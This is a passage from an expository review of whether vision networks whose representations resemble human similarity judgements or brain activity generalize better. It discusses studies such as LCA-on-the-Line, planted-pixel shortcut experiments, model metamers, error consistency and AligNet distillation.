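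The squared score doesn't distinguish very human-like networks from very unhuman ones, so these correlations support the U-shaped relationship rather than the simpler claim that human-like networks generalize better. ImageNet-A gives the simpler claim some support, because accuracy there followed the plain score more closely than the squared one. This partly fits the prediction for adversarial examples, but the theory doesn't explain why the five least aligned networks beat the five average ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that accuracy is too crude a measure of disagreement, so the U could still hold on ImageNet-A.

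### What could explain the left side of the U

According to the theorem, learning should get easier again only for networks that agree with people less than half the time. But the test centred the U on the average score of the 491 networks, not on 50%. If every network agreed with people on 60% to 80% of triplets, the theorem would predict that learning gets steadily easier as agreement rises, so the least aligned networks should learn worst.

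Sucholutsky and Griffiths don't argue that any network fell below 50%. In an appendix, they describe older, weaker networks as near 0.5 but don't specify the measure. A score of 0.5 would be chance on the triplet measure, but a correlation of 0.5 is well above chance.

Geometry also makes it hard for a network to fall far below chance. For two large groups of points, such as pictures of dogs and pictures of trucks, the average squared distance between the groups is never noticeably smaller than the average within them. So a network can't, on average, place dogs closer to trucks than pictures of the same kind are to each other. Individual triplets can still break this pattern, but a network would struggle to reverse human categories reliably. Consistent with this, the masked autoencoder that Takahashi and colleagues tested had a very low correlation with people's judgements, but not a negative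 one.

Even a network with reversed similarities might not learn quickly. Bob has to know that most answers are wrong before he can reverse them. The simple classifiers in the test have no step for detecting and undoing a reversal, and they generally work best when members of a class lie close together.

A more likely explanation is that particular kinds of network produce the left side of the U. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all the BEiT models, which first learn by predicting hidden patches of a picture, had very low representational alignment but learned well from few examples. Their list includes four BEiT models, enough to dominate a group of five. These networks may have learned distinctions that a trained classifier can pick out but raw similarity hardly reflects. If so, the left side of the U would reflect a weakness of the similarity score, and the networks would not have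 to disagree with people systematically.

The right side also has a competing explanation. Networks first trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection, tended to have both higher representational alignment and better few-shot learning, so the extra data could have produced both. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that representational alignment is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary. Several networks with low alignment scores did well, which is good evidence that alignment isn't necessary. The claim that it is often sufficient is harder to accept, because the score explains so little of the variance in robustness.

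### What a network's mistakes reveal

Besides similarity judgements, a network's mistakes can show how its categories compare with people's. *LCA-on-the-Line* uses the mistakes that networks make on ordinary ImageNet photographs to predict their accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Photographs of ostriches often have grass in them, so a network could recognize ostriches either by their long legs and necks or by the grass. When it gets an ostrich wrong, it will probably answer "crane" or "flamingo" if it relies on legs and necks, but it may answer "lion" if it relies on grass. A drawing of an ostrich still has the long legs but may not have the grass, so mistaking an ostrich for a crane suggests that the network uses features that will transfer to new kinds of picture.

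To measure how bad a mistake is, the researchers find the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the right and wrong answers, which is the smallest WordNet group that contains both. The distance is

D = I(right class) − I(lowest common ancestor)

where I(group) is −log₂ of the share of ImageNet's 1,000 classes that belong to the group. Since a single class has a share of 1/1,000, this simplifies to log₂ m, where m is the number of classes in the smallest shared group. An orca and a grey whale are the only two whales in ImageNet, so confusing them gives a distance of 1. If the smallest group containing a Dalmatian and a poodle is all 118 dogs, confusing those two gives 6.9. The largest possible distance is about 10, for two classes that have only the whole hierarchy in common. A network's score is its average distance over the pictures it gets wrong.

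This score doesn't give the basic level any special role. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as a much worse mistake than confusing two whales, only because ImageNet contains so many breeds. WordNet also has some odd groups, such as "coverings", so it is an imperfect stand-in for human judgments of similarity.

A simulation in *LCA-on-the-Line* illustrates the reasoning with four classes in two related pairs. One feature follows this hierarchy, with average values of 1 and 3 for one pair and 15 and 17 for the other. A second feature separates all four classes more clearly but ignores the pairs, and it is missing from the shifted data. A classifier that used the second feature made fewer errors on ordinary data than one that used the first (14% against 33%). On shifted data, its error rate rose to 75%, which is chance for four classes, while the other classifier's was 32%. The classifier that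 generalized better also had the smaller average distance (1.0 against 2.0). The researchers guaranteed this result by making the feature that follows the hierarchy the one that transfers, so whether it holds for real photographs has to be tested separately.

The researchers tested 75 networks, 36 trained with ImageNet labels and 39, mostly versions of CLIP, trained on pictures with text. The five shifted datasets were ImageNet-v2, whose newly collected photographs are much like the originals, and the four harder sets below. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation with accuracy on the shifted data.

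| Predictor, measured on ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| LCA distance, WordNet | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LCA distance, clustered hierarchies (average of 75) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The distance of a network's mistakes on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on the four harder sets far better than its ImageNet accuracy does. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of the ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 57.9% for CLIP's version of the same design. But the CLIP version's mistakes on those photographs were milder, with an average distance of 6.33 against 6.54, and it was more accurate on ImageNet-R, by 56.2% to 36.1%.

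The advantage of LCA distance over accuracy nearly disappears within each kind of network. For sketches, the correlations were 0.91 for accuracy and 0.89 for distance among networks trained on labels, and 0.93 and 0.92 among those trained with text. The clearest exception is ImageNet-A, where distance had the higher correlation among networks trained with text (0.83 against 0.76). Most of the strong overall result therefore comes from the difference between the two kinds of network. Networks trained with text make milder mistakes and do better on unfamiliar pictures, but they may have seen sketches and cartoons in training.

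### Hierarchies built by clustering

The last row of the table comes from a control for whether the hierarchy has to be human. For each network, the researchers averaged its representations of all the pictures in each ImageNet class. They then used a standard clustering method to sort the 1,000 averages into 2 clusters, 4 clusters and so on up to 512. Two classes count as close if they still share a cluster when the clusters are small. This gave 75 hierarchies, one per network, and the researchers used each in place of WordNet to score the mistakes of all 75 networks.

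The clustered hierarchies predicted accuracy better than WordNet on ImageNet-v2, nearly as well on ObjectNet, and moderately less well on sketches, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the four harder sets (all but ImageNet-v2), even the worst clustered hierarchy had correlations of at least 0.58, well above those for plain accuracy. On ObjectNet, for example, the correlation was 0.89, against 0.52 for plain accuracy.

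This weakens the claim that generalization depends on specifically human structure. Nobody designed these hierarchies to match human concepts, and some came from networks that generalize poorly. Perhaps any sensible ordering of the classes would work, because a network that has learned stable features tends to confuse classes that share them.

The clustered hierarchies still reflect human influence. People defined the 1,000 classes whose pictures the researchers averaged, and the networks had learned from human labels or text, so the hierarchies may have recovered much of WordNet. If they did so because dogs share more visible features with one another than with trucks, the result fits the view that useful categories come from the structure of the world. Human concepts would then be associated with good generalization because people have learned that structure, and a network could learn it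 without imitating them.

WordNet's lead of 0.13 to 0.18 on three of the datasets could reflect some benefit from human knowledge. The comparison lacks a sharper control, a hierarchy that is just as orderly but groups things in ways people wouldn't, such as by colour or usual background. If that hierarchy also predicted accuracy on sketches, human structure would hardly matter.

### Brain scans and patterns of error

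Later studies have compared more networks, often using brain activity in place of similarity judgements. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to have representations that more closely resembled the brain activity, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlations were no higher for accuracy on unfamiliar pictures: 0.53 for sketches, 0.52 for ImageNet-R and 0.46 for ImageNet-A.

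Brain similarity thus correlates with being a good classifier in general. To estimate roughly whether it also predicts accuracy on unfamiliar inputs beyond that, we can borrow the correlations between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the three shifted tests from Sucholutsky and Griffiths. After correcting for ImageNet accuracy, brain similarity would then correlate at about 0.17 with accuracy on sketches, 0.18 with accuracy on ImageNet-R and 0.06 with accuracy on ImageNet-A. These figures are only indicative because the two studies used different networks, but they are as small as the ones Sucholutsky and Griffiths found with human judgements.

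Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training and found that brain similarity rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards better performance. The theory of Saxe and colleagues offers a simpler explanation. If networks learn broad distinctions first, learning to tell animals from vehicles could raise brain similarity early, while accuracy on 1,000 narrow classes would improve only once the networks learned finer distinctions.

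The relationship is also weak for tiny changes to a picture that are designed to make a network err. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 networks on pictures in which each pixel was changed by at most 1/255 of its range. It compared their accuracy with their scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library for comparing vision networks with brains and behaviour. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the smallest changes. Under stronger attacks, scores on many of the individual behavioural tests were negatively correlated with robustness.

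A few specific tests predicted resistance to the attacks much better. Networks tended to be more resistant if they classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted, or if their responses to textured images matched those of early visual areas. Being human-like in one respect may therefore matter more than being human-like on average. Shape is a plausible candidate because Rosch and colleagues found that it was one of the features shared by members of a basic-level category.

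Networks can also become more accurate on unfamiliar pictures without making the same mistakes as people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger networks and datasets improved accuracy on out-of-distribution pictures, while agreement with people on individual pictures stayed low. Networks trained on larger and more varied data agreed with people more, but high accuracy evidently didn't require much agreement.

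Which networks are most human-like depends on how hard the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ranked 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much each reduced people's accuracy, because two distortions with the same settings rank may not be equally severe. Vision-language networks made the most human-like errors overall, though no network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Among the other networks, convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, were closer to people on mildly distorted pictures, while vision transformers, which relate patches across the whole picture, were closer on heavily distorted ones. A study that averages over all levels of distortion could therefore rank networks differently from one that uses only mild distortions, and find a different correlation between human-likeness and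 generalization.

### Data size and captions as common causes

The comparisons across existing networks are all hard to interpret because the networks differ in many ways at once. Larger networks trained on more pictures tend to be more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If they also tend to be more human-like, human-likeness and accuracy will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

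There is good evidence that scale makes networks more human-like in some respects. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 91 people deliver pictured objects to two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes. Each person saw a new object on each of 120 trials and might have to discover, for example, that one dinosaur liked metallic things. Another 82 people learned which objects earned higher rewards. The researchers then trained simple models on the representations of 86 networks, using the same sequences of pictures, and measured how well each model predicted people's choices.

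How well a network predicted human choices correlated with the number of pictures it had trained on (0.52) and with its size (0.48). CLIP networks took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task. This tests learning from few examples, which is close to what Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied, but it measures whether networks generalize as people do, not whether they cope with shifted data. The rules also concerned broad properties such as being metallic, edible or an animal, so the results can't show whether categories like "dog" play a special part.

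Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found a similar pattern with brain scans. Networks with more brain-like representations were also more accurate and more similar to the best-performing network, and all three measures rose with network size and the amount of training data. The researchers link this to local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a picture's nearest neighbors vary within the network's representations, which is lower in larger networks trained on more data. These results show how scale could produce both brain similarity and good performance, but they don't bear directly on unfamiliar inputs, because the paper uses "generalization" to mean accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

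Comparisons between networks trained on the same pictures are more informative. Demircan and colleagues compared networks of the same design, all trained on about 15 million captioned pictures. Some learned from both the pictures and the captions, as CLIP does, and others from the pictures alone, using SimCLR. The caption-trained networks predicted human choices better at every size, and they also did the tasks better. Captions therefore seem to help even when the number of pictures is the same. However, the researchers point out that a picture with a caption contains more information than the picture alone, so the two groups didn't learn from equal amounts of information.

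Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept a network's design and training pictures the same and varied only what it was trained to do. At one extreme it learned only to assign labels, and at the other only to model which images are likely, with nine mixtures in between. On each of six comparisons with people, including errors on distorted pictures and reliance on shape over texture, one of the mixtures came closest to human behavior. The mixtures also kept good accuracy on distorted pictures. Data and design can't explain these differences in human-likeness, but the change in training could still have affected human-likeness and accuracy separately. To test whether human-likeness improves generalization, researchers have to directly change which images a network treats as similar and then measure how well it generalizes.

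## The case that the resemblance is cosmetic

Sceptics doubt that similarity scores reveal much about how a network works. In photographs, shape, texture, colour and surroundings vary together, so two systems can agree on which things are alike while responding to different features. A network could therefore match people's similarity judgements without using anything like their concepts.

### A network that responds only to backgrounds

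Take four photographs: a cow in a pasture, a sheep on a hillside, a car in a street and a truck on a motorway. One network responds only to the objects and another only to the backgrounds. Suppose they give these cosine similarities:

| Pair | Object network | Background network | Background network after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and sheep | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Car and truck | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
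| Cow and truck | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sheep and truck | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cow and car | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sheep and car | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both networks put the six pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The odd-one-out task doesn't distinguish them either, since both pick the car when given the cow, the sheep and the car. Editing the photographs to put the sheep in the street and the car on the hillside leaves the object network's similarities unchanged, but makes the cow and the car the background network's closest pair. The correlation falls to −0.14, and the background network picks the sheep as the odd one out.

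The test needs pictures that would be grouped differently by background than by object. If the cow changed places with the car and the sheep with the truck, the correlation would still be 0.43, because both animals would be on roads and both vehicles on grass.

The background network is an extreme case of what Robert Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020 as shortcut learning. A network can label images correctly by using a shortcut that correlates with the category, as grass does with cows. It will also produce human-like similarities only if similar categories have similar shortcuts, as a cow's pasture resembles a sheep's hillside. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a feature like this a second-order confound.

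### Planted shortcuts

Dujmović and colleagues tested whether such confounds can make the usual measures misleading. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and added one pixel to each picture in a position that indicated its category. Networks trained on these pictures classified new pictures with the pixel perfectly but did no better than chance on pictures without it, so they relied on the pixel alone.

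In one version, the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories that an ordinary network represents as similar. When they showed both networks marked pictures, the pixel network's similarities matched the ordinary network's about as well as two ordinary networks match each other. When the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities, the match was much worse, although the pixel network classified just as well.

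They repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, and used a small white patch in place of the pixel. When they chose the patch's positions well, a network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and on the pictures without the patch.

Real shortcuts are unlikely to match a monkey's brain so closely, so in their last experiment Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of six categories. They put the pixels for living things closer to each other than to those for lifeless things, and put the pixels for faces near each other. The resulting network matched human brain scans as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. When the pixels were placed at random, the match was significantly worse.

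This last result matters most for category levels, because almost any feature that follows the same broad divisions could have the same effect. A good match on a few broad categories is therefore very weak evidence that a network has a category like "dog".

The experiments were partly artificial, because the macaques and people had seen the pictures without the added marks, while the networks saw them with the marks. The macaque comparison also used only eight categories, which form 28 pairs, while the 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.7 million. Finer distinctions among the THINGS objects would be harder to reproduce with a shortcut, though broad divisions could still account for much of the score. Dujmović and colleagues concede that they haven't shown that existing datasets contain such confounds, so their claim that mistaken conclusions from high scores are probable goes further than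 their evidence.

Defenders of similarity measures can reply that a match is informative whatever causes it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a full table of distances, with noise suitably handled, captures what any linear readout could extract from a representation. If two systems' tables match, a linear probe can draw the same distinctions among the tested items in both. But the tables don't show which features of the pictures carry those distinctions. A probe could also separate dogs from aeroplanes in the pixel network, but only while the pixel was present.

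Another defence comes from holists in the philosophy of mind, who hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On this view, two systems with the same similarities among their representations represent things in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the similarities can match for one set of items and not for another. In their simulation, one system compares points by distance and the other by direction from the origin. The two systems agree on clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart on both measures, but not on clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are the same distance apart as the first pair but lie in the same direction.

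The sceptics are right that a high similarity score doesn't show that two systems work in the same way. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, reaches much the same conclusion from the philosophy of science.

### Easy features dominate the similarities

Similarity scores can mislead even when a network has learned exactly what its designers intended. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about strings of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a one, and the hard question was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones.

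The networks answered both questions perfectly on new strings. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the answers, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. For a yes-or-no feature that is true half the time, variance is proportional to the squared distance between the average "yes" and the average "no". With ten times the variance, strings that differ on the easy question therefore lie roughly three times (√10) as far apart as strings that differ on the hard one, although the network needs both features equally.

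Networks trained to answer both an easy question and a hard one looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy question and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard questions looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier questions about the same digits.

Easy features take up more of a network's representation than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. When researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several incompatible ways, which spreads it over directions that don't match from one network to the next. Rare features account for less of the representation's variance too, even when the network has learned them perfectly.

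Something similar could happen with categories. If a network learns to tell animals from vehicles before it learns to tell dogs from cats, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts, the broad distinction may dominate its similarities even when it never confuses a dog with a cat. A close match with people may then reflect only agreement on the broad distinction. Which features dominate is hard to predict. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although shape was the slowest feature to learn. When each picture contained three objects, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

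This bias is also a problem for sceptics. The networks trained on hard questions computed the same answers but had low similarity scores, so a low score is not good evidence that two systems work differently.

A causal test is more informative. The researcher changes a representation along the direction associated with one feature and checks which answers change. Lampinen and colleagues used this method to flip all of a network's answers to the easy question without affecting its answers to the hard one. A smaller change flipped the hard answers without affecting the easy ones, so the hard feature controlled the network's behaviour despite its small share of the variance. But a causal test covers only the features that researchers have already found, usually with methods that favour the dominant ones, so it can confirm that a network uses a "dog" feature without ruling out that it also uses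 the grass.

### Images that only the network recognizes

A network may sort photographs of real things into the same categories as people do. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for images that don't occur in nature but that the network puts in those same categories. They recorded a photograph's representation at one layer of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image step by step until its representation at that layer nearly matched the photograph's. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label.

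The resulting image is called a model metamer, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognize objects, people should be able to tell what a metamer shows.

In the main experiments, just over 20 people sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the original photographs. Their accuracy was close to chance with metamers from the last layers, and many of these images looked like noise. So a network can agree with people about which photographs show dogs and still label as "dog" images that people don't recognize as dogs.

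Metamers are the opposite of adversarial examples, in which a change too small for people to notice alters the network's answer. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers easier to recognize, but people still recognized late-layer metamers less well than photographs. Metamers from self-supervised networks were no easier to recognize than those from networks trained on labels. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape didn't make their metamers easier to recognize either, even though it makes the networks more human-like on another test.

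Other networks also generally failed to recognize the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were mostly the ones people recognized. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks rather than from a way of seeing that all networks share. This is a problem for the strongest version of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree about natural photographs can disagree completely about other images.

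People might have private metamers too, but nobody can check, because the method requires complete access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues argue that private metamers are avoidable, since some changes to a network's training and design reduced them. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that human vision has none.

In the same study, the recognizability of final-layer metamers from 26 vision networks did not correlate significantly with the networks' performance on two tests of unfamiliar pictures (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17). Networks that were more human-like in which differences they ignored were thus no better at generalizing, so metamers are better evidence about human-likeness than about robustness.

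### Whether networks and people make the same mistakes

Error consistency compares mistakes on pictures that people can recognize. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, explain that two accurate classifiers agree on most pictures simply because both are right, so their few errors are the most informative cases. The measure, known in statistics as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

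κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 810 and both be wrong on 10, which gives an expected agreement of 0.82. If they share 10 errors, κ is 0, and if they share all 100, κ is 1. On one widely used set of distorted pictures, κ between people is about 0.39, which in this example would mean about 45 shared errors.

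Linsley and Serre argued in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks* (2023) that networks' strategies were becoming less like people's as the networks grew larger and more accurate. Newer results on errors are more favourable to networks. The 2026 ranking by Xu and colleagues put vision-language networks closest to people, though they still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that large image generators such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion, used as classifiers, match human errors better than any of the smaller networks the team trained.

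According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), these scores are too noisy to distinguish reliably between models, but the gap between people and machines is probably real.

Networks also differ from people when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, while the best network that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained in 2026 chose it nearly 70% of the time. None of these studies tests the leading commercial models of late 2026. Outside researchers can't run the metamer test on closed models, because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

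### Different measures of human-likeness disagree

If networks were becoming generally human-like, those that do well on one comparison with people should do well on others. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, tested this using the scores of 80 vision networks on 69 measures, including brain recordings, errors and reliance on shape. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. The two networks with the best overall Brain-Score ranked 71st and 75th when only the brain recordings counted.

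Much of the evidence on human-like concepts relies on odd-one-out agreement. Across 42 networks, this measure correlated more strongly with similarity to V1, an early visual area that responds to simple features such as edges, than with other tests of behaviour. We would expect the opposite from a measure of shared concepts.

Ahlert and colleagues interpret these low correlations to mean that human-likeness has several independent parts. They may be right, but this assumes that every measure is sound, and noise also lowers correlations.

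The experiment by Chang Ortega and colleagues avoids some of this uncertainty, because their 11 networks differed only in the share of generative training, which teaches a network which images are likely. They report a "sweet spot" between generative training and training on labels alone, but its position depended on the comparison. Networks best matched people's judgments of which parts of a picture are informative at a generative share of 0.3, and best matched people's uncertainty about labels at 0.8. Most other measures peaked at 0.5 or 0.6, so no single network was the most human-like on every measure.

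The result is also less striking at the generative end. A purely generative network never learns to name categories, so it could hardly do best on a test that depends on naming them. Reliance on shape rose steadily with the generative share, though the researchers consider the purely generative network's score unreliable. They do show that training on labels alone isn't the most human-like option. Anyone who claims that human-likeness improves generalization therefore has to specify which kind.

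### Prediction scores or controlled experiments

Sceptics also object more broadly to how networks are compared with people. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that classifying pictures accurately and predicting human errors well are not enough reason to call networks the best models of human vision. They want researchers to test networks as psychologists test people, by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the network's response changes as a person's does. Moving the sheep into the street is one such test. Researchers can also search for controversial stimuli, which are pictures on which two models predict different human judgements, and then ask people to judge them.

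The journal published the article with commentaries, and several commentators defended networks without disputing the need for better tests. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept that networks often fail to capture earlier findings about perception. They propose designing tasks closer to what vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, object to judging networks as one theory, because they see one network's failure as evidence against that network and not against the whole approach.

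Martin Schrimpf and other researchers who work on brain benchmarks were more critical. They complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no alternative model and avoided the public platforms for comparing models. This is a fair point about which model of vision is currently best, since a flawed model can still beat all its rivals, but it doesn't support inferring from a high score that a network uses human concepts. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues denied wanting to abandon networks and maintained that models should explain vision, not just predict data.

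That dispute is about explaining human vision, and a network could explain human vision poorly and still benefit from human-like structure. A pixel network shows that a network can have a high similarity score and still fail to generalize, but its makers designed it that way. In networks trained for ordinary purposes, human-like similarities may usually come from features that transfer to new pictures. The success of the clustered hierarchies in predicting accuracy suggests that the structure might also help without being specifically human. None of the sceptics' experiments made a network's similarities more human-like and then measured how well it generalized, so they can't rule out a benefit. Such an experiment would need a comparison network that gets the same extra training from a teacher whose similarities don't match people's.

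## Experiments that make a network's representations more human-like

Researchers can directly change which pictures a network treats as similar and then measure how well it generalizes. The most thorough such experiment is AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They used human odd-one-out choices to make this change in several networks, then tested the networks on new tasks and unfamiliar pictures. They also trained copies of the networks the same way, but with a teacher network they had not fitted to human judgements. For some of the tests, comparing the two versions shows how much of the improvement comes from the human data.

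### How AligNet works

There are too few human judgements to tune a large network on them directly. The choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted one strong network, the teacher, to these choices and used it to label triplets of other pictures. They then trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's similarities, a technique called distillation.

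The teacher was a large version of SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, as CLIP did. It represents a picture as a list x of 1,152 numbers. The researchers replaced each list with

x′ = Wx + b

where the table of weights W stretches and rotates the space and b shifts it. They chose W and b to bring the teacher's odd-one-out probabilities close to people's. A single choice doesn't reveal how torn a person was, so they first used a statistical model called VICE to estimate how likely people are to give each of the three answers. A penalty kept W close to a uniform stretch, so that pictures that were close neighbours would stay close. The fitting raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, with an estimated maximum of 66.7%.

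Next, the researchers ran ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures through the fitted teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, so a triplet might contain two dogs and a teapot. Three pictures drawn at random would rarely have much in common.

For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability that each of the three pairs is the most alike. Training adjusts the student to reduce

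loss = (1/B) × Σ_s Σ_pairs p × ln(p / q) + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here B is the number of triplets s processed together, p is the teacher's probability for a pair, and q is the student's. The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second part grows as the student's weights θ move away from their values before tuning, θ₀. This protects what the student has already learned, and λ sets how strongly.

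Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.80 to the pair of a Dalmatian and a poodle, 0.15 to the Dalmatian and a truck, and 0.05 to the poodle and the truck. Leaving out the second part of the loss, a student that gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a loss of 0.35 on this triplet, and one that gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 has a loss of 0.03. Both students would pick the truck as the odd one out, so training on the probabilities also teaches the student how clear-cut each answer is.

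The student models were all vision transformers. Some had been trained on ImageNet labels, some on images alone (DINOv1 and DINOv2), one to write captions for images (CapPa), and one to match captions to images (a smaller SigLIP).

### Agreement with people after tuning

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the networks at several levels of generality with their Levels dataset, for which each participant judged 330 triplets online. They merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 717 before sampling so that its many dogs and birds would not dominate. Participants took longest on coarse triplets, a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 3.1 for fine triplets and 2.0 for boundary triplets.

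Tuning also changed the results most on the coarse triplets. The students agreed with the majority of people on 35–57% of these triplets before tuning and 66–69% afterwards. One person agrees with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The supplement also gives scores for two simpler treatments. In one, Muttenthaler and colleagues left the network unchanged and fitted a linear map to THINGS, as they had done with the teacher. In the other, they tuned the network with a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices.

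| Network | Original | Linear map only | Tuned, teacher not fitted to people | Tuned, teacher fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

For SigLIP and CapPa, the linear map worked about as well as the full procedure, so these networks must already have contained the broad divisions people use, in a form that stretching and rotating the space could bring out. This is to be expected of networks trained on captions, but the map also took DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, to 66%. The ImageNet classifier gained only five points. These results support the idea that a large and varied collection of pictures contains much of the human arrangement of objects,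 even when raw similarity hardly reflects it.

Agreement with people changed less on fine triplets. The tuned students agreed with people on 59–63% of them, below the 66% for one person, and DINOv1 didn't improve. The smallest ImageNet classifier rose from 51.3% to 58.9%, but it reached 58.8% with a teacher that hadn't been fitted to the human data. The human data therefore mainly affected comparisons between different kinds of things, which are the comparisons in THINGS.

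Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, which of three pictures was least like the others. They stress that it scored below the tuned networks on coarse triplets. But it scored 61.3% without AligNet tuning, almost the same as a single person.

### Which distances changed

The researchers measured the distances between ImageNet pictures before and after the tuning to see which category levels it affected. They used WordNet to decide which classes share a basic or superordinate category. The table gives the average changes, in standard deviations, calculated from their regression results. A negative number means the pictures in a pair moved closer together relative to other pairs.

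| Network and teacher | Same subordinate category | Same basic category | Same superordinate category | Different superordinate categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, fitted teacher | −2.25 | −1.99 | −0.62 | +0.47 |
| DINOv1, fitted teacher | −2.19 | −1.89 | −0.43 | +0.41 |
| ImageNet classifier, fitted teacher | −1.73 | −1.51 | −0.75 | +0.40 |
| ImageNet classifier, unfitted teacher | +1.78 | +1.45 | −0.83 | −0.10 |

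With the fitted teacher, pictures of two dog breeds moved closer together almost as much as two pictures of the same breed. Pictures of a dog and another kind of animal moved closer by much less, and pictures of a dog and a vehicle moved apart. For SigLIP and DINOv1, the biggest difference between neighbouring columns is between pairs from the same basic category and pairs that share only a superordinate category. For the ImageNet classifier, it is between pairs that share only a superordinate category and pairs that don't share one. These are changes in distance, so they don't show where similarity drops most sharply in the finished networks.

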